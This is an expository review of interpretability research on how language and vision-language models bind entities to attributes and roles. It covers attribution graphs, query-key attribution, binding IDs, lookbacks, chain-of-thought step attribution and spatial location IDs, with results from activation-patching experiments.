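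The relations are harder to read from the graph. The edge from Dallas to Texas means that the Dallas features strengthen the Texas features. A reader adds "is a city in" from general knowledge, and would probably do the same if the model had only learned that the two words often occur together. The California test also replaces one filler with another rather than exchanging two fillers.

A role swap would need a prompt with at least two candidates. Suppose Ann lives in Dallas, Ben lives in Oakland, and the question is the capital of Ben's state. The graph might contain a path from Oakland through California to Sacramento. If we swapped the names, the path would run through Texas instead, but the graph might not explain why the model used one city and not the other, because that choice depends on attention.

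Attribution graphs treat the attention weights on a prompt as constants, which makes the connections between features linear. A graph can trace what an attention head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the connection exists because the earlier "Sally" came after "Aunt". They say this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

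### Why one token attends to another

Query-key attribution explains the attention weights that the graphs hold fixed. The match between a query and a key is a bilinear score, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ · uᵢᵀWvⱼ + remainder

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the token that attends, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the token it attends to. The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remainder covers constant terms and anything the features don't capture. Swapping the query and key features gives a different term, so "aunt" on the query side with "Sally" on the key side is distinct from the reverse.

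In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added these scores to attribution graphs, along with a measure of how much each head contributed to each edge. For the Aunt Sally text, they found that the earlier "Sally" token carried a feature for names of aunts and uncles, which matched features at the second "Aunt". When they suppressed this feature only where the relevant heads compare queries with keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

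Another of their examples comes closer to testing a relation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. Fairly similar features at "banana" contributed to both answers, but through different attention heads, whereas Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question. In one group of heads, yellow and banana together raised attention, while red and banana lowered it. Another group did the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a yellow feature with a red one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "yes" to "no".

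The important difference between the two answers was therefore in the edges. The pairs of features that controlled each head explained it, while a list of the features at "banana" would not have. These pairs show that the model checked whether two things belong together. They don't show that it tracked which thing had which role, since a color and a fruit can't sensibly swap roles.

For "the dog bit the man", a reader could name the roles only if one of the matching features meant something like "the one who bit". Without such a feature, the scores might change when the nouns are swapped but still be hard to interpret. Kamath and colleagues leave the binding of entities to future work. Their method also needs an extension for rotary position encodings, which are not part of the residual stream. Because more attention to one token leaves less for the others, explaining why a head attended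 to one noun can require explaining why it did not attend to the other. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* describes a related method that searches the tokens for low-dimensional signals with a provable causal effect on where heads attend.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training a set of features in advance. They choose a property, such as being the box that contains the jam, and collect keys that match the query on that property and keys that don't. Then they compute

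ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matches − average of qkᵀ over mismatches

where q is a query and k is a key. What matches and mismatches have in common cancels out. The main directions of ΔC give the small parts of the query and key spaces in which the head compares the property.

They applied this to prompts with nine objects in nine boxes, for example a hat in box O and jam in box Z, followed by a question about which box contains the jam. Language models can find the answer using the jam's identity, or they can use its place in the list and retrieve the second box because the jam was the second object. Both methods are related to binding IDs, the tags that language models attach to an entity and its attribute. In Llama 3.1-8B, the order signal usually occupied two or three dimensions and the identity signal nine or ten.

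To test the signals, Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either signal alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Because the words stayed the same, this test comes close to swapping bindings inside the model.

The method also divides each attention score into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder, which is more informative than the total. In one example, the order signal led the head to give some weight to a wrong box, a mistake that could be invisible in the final attention weights. The sizes of the parts are harder to interpret. The identity part was larger in that head, possibly because its signal has more dimensions, and some of the score remained unexplained.

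A reader can name what each part represents only because the researchers chose it beforehand. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing which features to look for. An order signal also doesn't identify a role, because listing the jam before the hat would change their places in the list but not the facts. For a relation between two participants, researchers would have to define matches by role, for instance by pairing a question about who bit with the biter's token, and vary the order in which the sentences mention the two. The scores could then separate role from order, if the model represents them separately.

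### Links between written steps

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and these steps can themselves be the nodes of a graph. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 such chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. One of their methods restarts the model many times from a given sentence and compares the continuations:

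importance(S → later sentence) = P(later sentence | S kept) − P(later sentence | S replaced)

This includes indirect effects, since S may affect the later sentence through another sentence in between. A second method aims at direct effects by preventing all later tokens from attending to S and measuring how much the token probabilities in each later sentence change.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. At sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and restarting the reasoning from there made a correct answer much more likely. The attention test linked the decision in sentence 12 to recheck the 20 to the discovery of a conflicting answer in sentence 43 and the explanation of the error in sentence 66. These links make sense as steps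 in a correction.

The two methods agreed only modestly. Their scores correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which instead deletes one step at a time, records how the log probability of every later step changes, and fits a linear model with one coefficient for each earlier step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT predicted the model's behavior better than the attention test did, by up to 15% to 30% depending on the model. The measure was based on perturbing the steps, which favors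 a method fitted to deletions.

The linear model also can't represent a conclusion that needs two premises together. Suppose an answer needs both the step "Dallas is in Texas" and the step "the capital of Texas is Austin". Each step gets full credit, as each feature does when leave-one-out scores are computed for the product of two features, and the scores don't show that the steps are needed together. Wei and colleagues note that a model with logical combinations of steps could replace the linear one.

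Links between steps may also reflect how close the steps are more than how they are logically related. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the attention-test scores with the connections between steps apparent from the text, such as one step drawing a conclusion from another. For the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the scores predicted these connections better than chance but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. Either the scores are noisy or the model depends on its earlier steps in ways that aren't apparent from the text.

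In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a second language model reads each pair of steps and labels the link between them as, for example, an inference, background knowledge or a repetition. The labels make the graph easier to read, but they describe the text and aren't evidence of what the first model used.

None of these graphs separates the roles within a sentence. If a chain goes from "Ann is taller than Ben" to "Ben is shorter than Ann", swapping the names in both sentences could leave the link between them unchanged. A better test would swap the names only in the premise and check whether the conclusion reverses. The resampling method of Bogdan and colleagues is poorly suited to this test because it counts a replacement as different only if its embedding, a vector that summarizes the sentence, is different enough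 from the original's. "Ben is taller than Ann" uses the same words as the original premise, so the method would probably discard it.

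## How do language models tie entities to their attributes?

Scores for written steps reveal little about how a model keeps Ann's height apart from Ben's within one sentence. Suppose a prompt mentions a green square and a blue circle, then asks for the square's color. To explain the answer "green", we need to know what marks "green" as the square's color and how the model uses the question to find that mark. We also need evidence that changing the mark alone would change the answer. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such marks by editing language models' internal activations while leaving the prompt unchanged.

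### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches one tag, a binding ID, to both "green" and "square", and a different one to both "blue" and "circle". When the question mentions the square, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching ID. In this account, the model attaches the tags by simple addition. For the k-th pair,

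activation at the entity = f(entity) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute = f(attribute) + b_A(k)

where f represents the content of the word, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) together make up the ID.

Suppose the first two numbers in a vector stand for green and blue, and the third for the ID. "Green" with the first ID is (1, 0, 0) and "blue" with the second is (0, 1, 1). If we add (0, 0, 1) to "green" and subtract it from "blue", we get (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The colors have exchanged IDs, so the model should now answer that the square is blue. Addition can preserve bindings here, though it couldn't when a whole scene had to fit into one vector, because each token has its own vector, which keeps the ID on "green" separate from the one on "blue".

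Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea mostly on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. A typical prompt put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for Bob's city. When they replaced the activations at one person's country with those from another prompt, the answer for that person changed to match and the other person's answer stayed the same. They also altered the position codes so that the two names gradually moved past each other, but this hardly affected the answers, so the model wasn't pairing names with countries by their positions.

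In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs. They averaged activations over 500 samples, which canceled out the particular names and countries and left the difference between the first ID and the second. They then added this difference at one token and subtracted it at the other. The accuracies below count the original pairing as correct, so 0% means the model consistently mixed up the two people.

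| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Edit the countries with random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Exchanging both sets of IDs restores the original matches, so accuracy recovers. Random vectors fail, which shows that the particular direction of the disturbance matters, not just its size.

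Many combinations of real IDs also work as IDs. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original IDs with new ones from a plane spanned by differences between real IDs. The model confused the two entity-attribute pairs when their new IDs were close together and distinguished them when the IDs were far apart. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a binding subspace, a set of directions that the model uses to keep pairs separate.

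Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families responded to exchanges of binding IDs, and larger models did so more reliably. The IDs also partly transferred between tasks. In a test with three people and three countries, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, accuracy was 88% with IDs estimated from the same task, 71% with IDs from a task about colored shapes, 47% with IDs from short biographies, and 31% with random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

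### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

In these prompts, the number k is also the pair's place in the list, so a tag might just mean "first" or "second". In 2024, Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui identified an ID that encodes this order and showed that it controls which attribute the model retrieves. This is compatible with the result on moved names, because the model records the order in its activations as it reads, and changing the position codes afterward does not change that record.

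*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model uses ordering IDs to answer a question. In a "lookback", the model copies one piece of information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. There, an attention head turns the pointer into a query that matches the address's key, and the head then copies the content to the later token.

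In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and Llama-3-70B must then answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. It does this with two lookbacks. The first uses the ordering IDs of the character and the container to retrieve the ordering ID of the drink, and the second uses that ID to retrieve the word for the drink.

An experiment by Prakash and colleagues indicates that the model first identifies a drink by its position in the story and then retrieves the word. In the original story, beer came first and coffee second, and the correct answer was "coffee". A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and replaced the drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the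 model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. The copied activations evidently encoded "the first drink" rather than "tea". When they copied activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word.

The main experiments used only 80 stories at a time. Every story had two characters and was one the model answered correctly. With only two characters, "first" and "second" are enough to find the answer.

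### Positional, lexical and reflexive signals

Longer lists showed that order is only part of the mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three signals. Their example lists what four people love: ale for Ann, jam for Joe, pie for Pete and tea for Tim. The question is what Tim loves. A second prompt gives ale to Joe, pie to Ann, jam to Pete and tea to Tim, and asks about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each signal then leads to a different word:

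| Signal | What it carries over from the second prompt | Resulting answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

If the copied activations had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The reflexive signal is needed for questions like "Who loves tea?" Language models of this kind read from left to right, so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The lexical signal therefore has nothing to match at "Tim", and the model must first get a pointer to "Tim" in some other way and then follow it. To check that this pointer differs from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the first. Copying activations from the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod",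 but copying them from the next layer did.

They found the same pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. With 20 groups of three entities, the positional signal almost completely determined Gemma-2-2B's answers when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighboring groups. The lexical signal helped most when the answer was the last entity in its group, and the reflexive signal helped most when the answer was the first.

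Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula that scores each group i as a possible source of the answer:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three signals point to, and the w's are the signals' weights. N is a bell curve that spreads the positional signal over nearby groups, and the brackets equal 1 for the group named and 0 for all others. The formula's predictions matched Gemma-2-2B's with an average score of 0.95, where 1 means identical probabilities. A version in which position picks out exactly one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. With the bell curve, the positional signal alone averages 0.76, so the curve accounts for much of the improvement and the other two signals account for the rest.

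### Which relation connects them?

If an entity has several attributes, tagging each one with its owner isn't enough to tell them apart. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) includes a text in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Austin" and "Berlin" both belong to Jose, so the model also has to track which is his birthplace and which is his residence.

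Dai and colleagues found two numbers in the activations at each attribute, one for the entity and one for the relation. For example, "Berlin" has the numbers (2, 2) because it belongs to the second person and the second relation. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along two directions, with entities along one and relations along the other. Disturbing the activations along these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

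Dai and colleagues also asked the model to complete the analogy "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" Increasing the relation number at the example answer lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the next relation. Of these results, this is the closest to Smolensky's grid of roles and fillers. But the relation number mainly records the order in which the text introduces relations, though relations with similar meanings also get similar values. The examples link people and objects to places and jobs, which can't swap roles with them the way a dog and a man can. They leave open how a model assigns the numbers when an entity in one sentence becomes an attribute in another.

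### What a score on "green" leaves out

On an ordinary prompt, the positional, lexical and reflexive signals all lead to the same word. Suppose a prompt lists people and their foods. One model works out that Tim is fourth and retrieves the fourth food, while another retrieves the food paired with Tim. If both work perfectly, they give the same answer for every such list, even after two people swap positions or foods, so role swaps can't distinguish them. If they also treat missing words alike, any score based on removing words is identical for both, and so is any heatmap made from those scores. We can tell the models apart only by editing their activations or by using a list long enough for the positional signal to blur.

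A heatmap also cannot show the binding IDs. Suppose a model gives the first ID to "square" and "green" and the second to "circle" and "blue". If it swapped the two IDs, the same words would still match and the heatmap would be the same. A score on "green" cannot show which ID the word carries, because removing the word removes both its content and its ID. In the exchange experiments, the answers reversed although every word stayed the same, so the difference can't come from the words.

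A heatmap that highlights "green" instead of "blue" is some evidence of binding, as highlighting the right cube was in CLEVR-XAI, but it doesn't show what links the color to the square. Scores for internal activations could show more. Because the activation is the sum of a content part and an ID part, gradient times activation can be divided into a score for each. But this requires first finding the binding subspace, as Lee and colleagues did for the order and identity signals in queries and keys.

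### What makes these mechanisms emerge?

Training affects which signal a model relies on, even when its answers are equally good. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on lists of colored shapes. A second list assigned an item to each shape, and the model had to say which item went with, for instance, the red shape. After training on lists of up to eight shapes, it answered perfectly at those lengths but was right only 37.2% of the time on longer lists. After further training on pictures of the shapes, then on a mixture of pictures and text, its accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

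Patching experiments like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the original model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer. The model trained on pictures relied mostly on the lexical signal, which Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic. They attribute this to the fact that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position in the input doesn't help predict the answer. Exposure to longer inputs can't explain the whole improvement, because inserting meaningless tokens into the text raised accuracy only to 57.5%. Qwen's vision-language models also relied more on the lexical signal than the corresponding text models, though the difference was small in two of three generations.

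In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked whether such mechanisms depend on a model's design or its training data. They gave each network one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, made from arbitrary tokens, and had it complete a second example with different tokens. To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the tokens, they replaced the average activation for one pattern with that for the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer the other pattern requires.

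| Property of the training data | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50 | Near 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that always fill the same role | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

In the last row, networks answered almost perfectly on data like their training data at both high and low flip rates. When every token always filled the same role, a network could learn each token's role without representing the pattern. With a small vocabulary, these networks failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles.

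The networks' design mattered much less. Transformers with modified attention still had high flip rates, and even a network with no attention reached 100%. Diversity also mattered in a second task that required binding, with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The flip rate for binding IDs was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. It fell from 100% to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute.

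The results for small networks may not carry over directly to large language models, which learn binding IDs even though names and colors usually have fixed roles in ordinary language. A low flip rate also doesn't rule out every form of binding, because the test detects only mechanisms that an average vector can switch. Still, the results agree with Uselis and colleagues' finding that dual encoders learned systematic binding when their training covered enough combinations.

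### Attention, probes and short prompts

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes, without experiments, that attention weights can be interpreted as measures of how strongly a model binds a filler to a role. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads that attend to the right word produce the answer. Each prompt gave the cities where two people live and then began to repeat the sentence about one of them. For three models, Xu took the five heads that attended most to the correct city and replaced their outputs with averages. For comparison, Xu did the same to heads that attend to the previous token and to random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

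| Model | Original accuracy | Change without the selected heads | Change without previous-token heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.0% | +37.4 points | −5.8 | −7.6 |
| OLMo 1B | 79.0% | −26.6 | −32.0 | +6.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91.0% | −9.2 | −37.6 | about −6 |

In Pythia, the five heads that appeared to find the answer made the model worse, and four of them attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. When Xu excluded heads of that kind, the five best remaining heads did support the task, and removing them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo, however, the same exclusion discarded heads that the model needed.

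Pythia is an extreme case. It could barely do the task, and the selected heads attended to the correct city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as to the wrong one. Attention was a better guide in *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), which looked for heads that attend from a variable in code to its definition. Disabling the top eight lowered accuracy at filling in variable names much more than disabling eight random heads did. Attention can suggest which heads to test, but testing them requires an intervention such as disabling them.

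A successful probe needs the same check, and a probe can also miss a binding that the model uses. In Buzeta and colleagues' text-trained model, probes had difficulty reading a shape's color from the shape's token, although the model answered correctly. The model had stored matching positions instead of joining the color to the shape.

Most of this evidence comes from short prompts built from templates. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how models update a binding after a swap, using boxes named by letters, single-token objects, and only one swap per prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer prompts by inserting sentences without entities between the groups. Their account fit well with less filler, but at 10,000 tokens the lexical signal was weaker and the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart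 from the first group.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then add, remove or move objects. Probes at the last token before CodeLlama-13B's answer could detect which objects the prompt had mentioned, but they identified the box that held a mentioned object less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The model apparently collects the relevant information once it reaches the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of every box.

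The model also binds removals poorly to specific boxes. When a prompt says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag to "jar" that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just Box 2. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of errors, which they then observed. Canceling the tag partly corrected these errors.

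## How do models represent which object is the target and which the reference?

Binding IDs in text record which attribute belongs to which entity. The question "Is the square to the left or right of the circle?" also makes the square the target and the circle the reference, like the cup and the bottle in *CREG*. To answer, a model needs to know where both shapes are and which is the target. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) looked for these two kinds of information separately in models that answer questions about pictures.

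### Two ways to reverse the answer

The correct answer reverses if the two objects trade places in the picture or trade roles in the question. Song and colleagues call the first change a location swap and the second a role reversal. A model passes a paired test only if it answers both the original and the changed version correctly.

They tested ten vision-language models on drawings of two or three colored shapes and on What'sUp, a benchmark of photographs with objects in controlled positions. On the drawings, five models had perfect accuracy and passed every paired test: Pixtral-12B and two sizes each of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. No model was perfect on the photographs. The last column of the table is the square of each model's accuracy, which is roughly the share of pairs it would get right if its errors were random.

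| What'sUp photographs | Accuracy | Role reversal | Location swap | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.35% | 75.15% | 72.57% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 88.85% | 83.53% | 77.39% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.85% | 81.03% | 78.31% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 89.15% | 83.51% | 78.75% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 88.97% | 83.09% | 76.50% | 79.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.60% | 89.36% | 86.53% | 87.6% |
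| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.32% | 94.30% | 92.23% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 94.72% | 92.22% | 88.49% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.31% | 89.17% | 88.49% | 88.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.49% | 72.88% | 70.33% | 71.4% |

The gaps between accuracy and consistency on photographs are weak evidence that models find swaps especially difficult. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, for example, has 88.85% accuracy, but its consistency is 81.03% on role reversals and 78.31% on location swaps. Song and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that high accuracy can hide inconsistent reasoning. But consistency requires two correct answers, so it would be lower than accuracy even if errors were scattered at random. All ten models score slightly above the level expected from random errors on role reversals and slightly below it on location swaps.

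The paired tests are more informative when a written description replaces the picture. Given descriptions of the What'sUp scenes, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 70.39% of questions correctly but got both questions right in only 42.81% of role-reversal pairs. If its errors were independent, that second figure would be about 50%. The scores imply that about 93% of its errors came in pairs where it got the other question right, most likely because it gave the same answer to both. Song and colleagues also tested the text-only language models inside these systems. On descriptions of the drawings, the Vicuna models nearly always answered "left" or "above", scoring 50% on individual questions and 0% on both paired tests.

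Cui, Yang and colleagues, who mirrored the position codes of vision encoders, found the same pattern with pictures. For 64% to 93% of the errors their main models made on left–right and up–down questions, the model gave the same answer when the two objects swapped roles in the question. They point out that this doesn't identify the cause. A model might fail to bind the roles, fail to find the objects, or ignore the reference and answer from the target's place in the picture.

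That last shortcut can also pass both tests when there is one shape on each side, much as model P got both of its pictures right by checking halves of the picture. Three shapes in a row are a better test, because the middle one is to the right of one neighbor and to the left of the other. A rule that looks only at the target's place can correctly answer at most five of the six questions about such a row. The drawings included these rows, so the perfect scores on them are evidence that those five models used both objects.

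### From the picture to the question's words

To find where a model holds this information, Song and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of inputs that differ by one swap, patching one group of tokens at one layer from the first run into the second. The margin measures which answer the model now prefers:

M = score of the first run's answer − score of the second run's answer

The recovery rate is the share of pairs for which M is positive after patching. It was measured in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, using only pairs for which the model had preferred the right answer both times.

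For location swaps, patching works on the image tokens in the early to middle layers and on the names of the two objects in the question in the middle layers. In the late layers, it works on the final token, from which the model produces its answer. With written descriptions, patching worked on the names in the description instead of on image tokens. Patching those names recovered the answer in up to about 95% of pairs in the vision-language models and 73% in their text-only counterparts.

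For role reversals, patching works on the names in the question and later on the final token. Patching the picture cannot have an effect, because the picture comes before the question and the models process tokens from left to right, so the picture's activations are identical in both runs.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, had already found the middle stage of this route. They copied activations from a run on a mirrored photograph, and copying only those at the objects' names changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. They proposed that in these layers each name carries a spatial ID, a vector component that encodes where the object is.

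Song and colleagues computed such components, which they call location IDs, by subtraction. For every object in their training scenes, they took the activation at its name and subtracted the average for all objects of the same color and shape. They then averaged what was left over all objects in the same place:

ID(place) = average of (activation − mean activation for that color and shape)

Suppose the activation at "red circle" is (5, 1) when the circle is on the left and (5, 3) when it is on the right, and the activations at "blue square" for the same two positions are (1, 2) and (1, 4). The means are (5, 2) for the circle and (1, 3) for the square. Subtracting each object's mean from its activations leaves the same two location IDs for both objects, (0, −1) for left and (0, 1) for right. The method also gives a separate set of IDs for the tokens of the picture or the description.

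Next, they swapped the two objects' location IDs, putting the reference's ID at the target's name and the target's ID at the reference's name, and left the picture and question unchanged. In the best layer, this reversed the answer for 75.0% of examples in LLaVA, 93.8% in InternVL and 87.5% in Pixtral. The rates were lower with written descriptions (53.6%, 87.0% and 82.3%) and lower again in the text-only models (47.4%, 65.1% and 46.4%). Random directions of the same length had much less effect.

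In another test, they copied the image tokens from a swapped scene into the original run. This changed the location information at the names in later layers and reversed 51% to 69% of answers, averaged over the patched layers. The names therefore seem to get their location information from the image.

Kang and colleagues found a similar but less clear effect in 11 models on photographs from the COCO collection. Editing the spatial IDs reversed the median model's preference on about 64% of questions, but editing with random noise also reversed it on 29.5%. Their edits also changed answers about whether one object was near another or between two others. This suggests that the IDs encode locations, which the models can use to judge several relations.

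### Two sources of spatial order

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier stage, the image tokens. Their pictures contained three objects in a row or column, and the model had to complete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". They trained probes on the squares' tokens to read each square's place in the row, then applied the probes to the empty background. The background tokens above and below a square gave the same reading as the square, so the readings divided the picture into vertical strips.

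Swapping the whole strips reliably changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but swapping only the tokens of the left and right squares did not. Song and colleagues also found that patching strips worked better than patching the objects alone. This is a problem for tests of heatmaps, because a faithful map for a spatial question might put heat on empty background. CLEVR-XAI would count this as an error, and the background heat could make maps as diffuse as those in *CREG*.

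To see what the language model contributes, Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the information about order from the image tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same color alone in the center of a picture, and took the background tokens from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on squares and to 43% on pictures of everyday objects, where chance is 33%. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in the middle layers now changed the answer, which means that the language model had computed an order itself. They conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of spatial order and the language model a weaker second source.

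Pixtral was an exception. Its language model seemed to do all the work, and it answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

The vision encoder and the language model also encode different things. Cui, Prakash and colleagues used patching to make a square's absolute place in the picture conflict with its order among the squares. The vision encoder's signal supported both the answer based on place and the answer based on order, while the language model's own signal supported almost only the answer based on order. The encoder therefore supplies both the absolute places that model P relies on and the order that model R checks.

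The two studies seem to disagree about whether the model reads a location from the words of the question or from the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, suggest that both are right about different tasks. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B one picture but replaced the activations of the question's words with those from a run on another picture. For questions about a spatial relation, the answer followed the copied activations for 98% of drawings and 91% of photographs. For questions about what an object was, the answer followed the picture for 100% and 97%. The question about the color of a square resembles the second task because it is about a property of an object, but it also requires finding the right square. Salazar and colleagues did not test a question that combines the two tasks.

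It is also risky to infer what a model normally does from what it does when part of it is disabled. Blocking the final token from attending to the picture barely affected accuracy, even at naming objects, because the model could get the information through the question's words instead. Similarly, the order that the language model builds when the encoder's signal is missing may matter little in ordinary use.

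### The role direction

Location IDs don't record which object the question asks about. To find a signal for that, Song and colleagues compared the activations at an object's name when it was the target with those when the same object was the reference. They used two wordings:

- "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?"
- "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?"

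The blue square is the target in both, but it comes first in one and second in the other. The role direction is the average, over many objects and both wordings, of

activation as target − activation as reference

Suppose being the target adds r to an activation and coming first adds o. The difference is r + o in the first wording and r − o in the second, so the average is r. This avoids the problem with the boxes of jam and hats, where the signal Lee and colleagues found was for order rather than role. In Song and colleagues' held-out scenes, the differences for individual objects pointed in much the same direction as the average.

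To disrupt the roles, they subtracted this direction at the target's name and added it at the reference's name. If the direction captured everything that separates the two roles, the edit would swap them. The edit reduced the models' preference for the correct answer more than random directions of the same length did, especially in the early to middle layers. Larger edits had larger effects, and the result held for both wordings. This shows that the direction matters, but a weaker preference for the correct answer is less convincing evidence than the reversals that followed the edits to location IDs.

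Even when the order varies, the target in both questions follows "is the" and is the grammatical subject, so the direction could mark the subject of the sentence rather than a spatial role. A question such as "Does the green triangle have the blue square on its left or right?" would distinguish these possibilities, because its subject is the reference.

### What the comparison still needs

A role direction is one input to the comparison, and the location IDs are another. To see what else the model needs, let x be an object's horizontal position, −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Let s be its role, +1 for the target and −1 for the reference. The answer is "left" if the following sum is negative and "right" if it is positive:

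s(target) · x(target) + s(reference) · x(reference)

If the square on the left is the target and the circle on the right is the reference, the sum is (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −2. If the roles are reversed, the sum is +2. Without the multiplication by s, the sum would be 0 in both cases. The answer therefore depends on a product of role and place, much as Smolensky's tensor products multiply each filler by its role.

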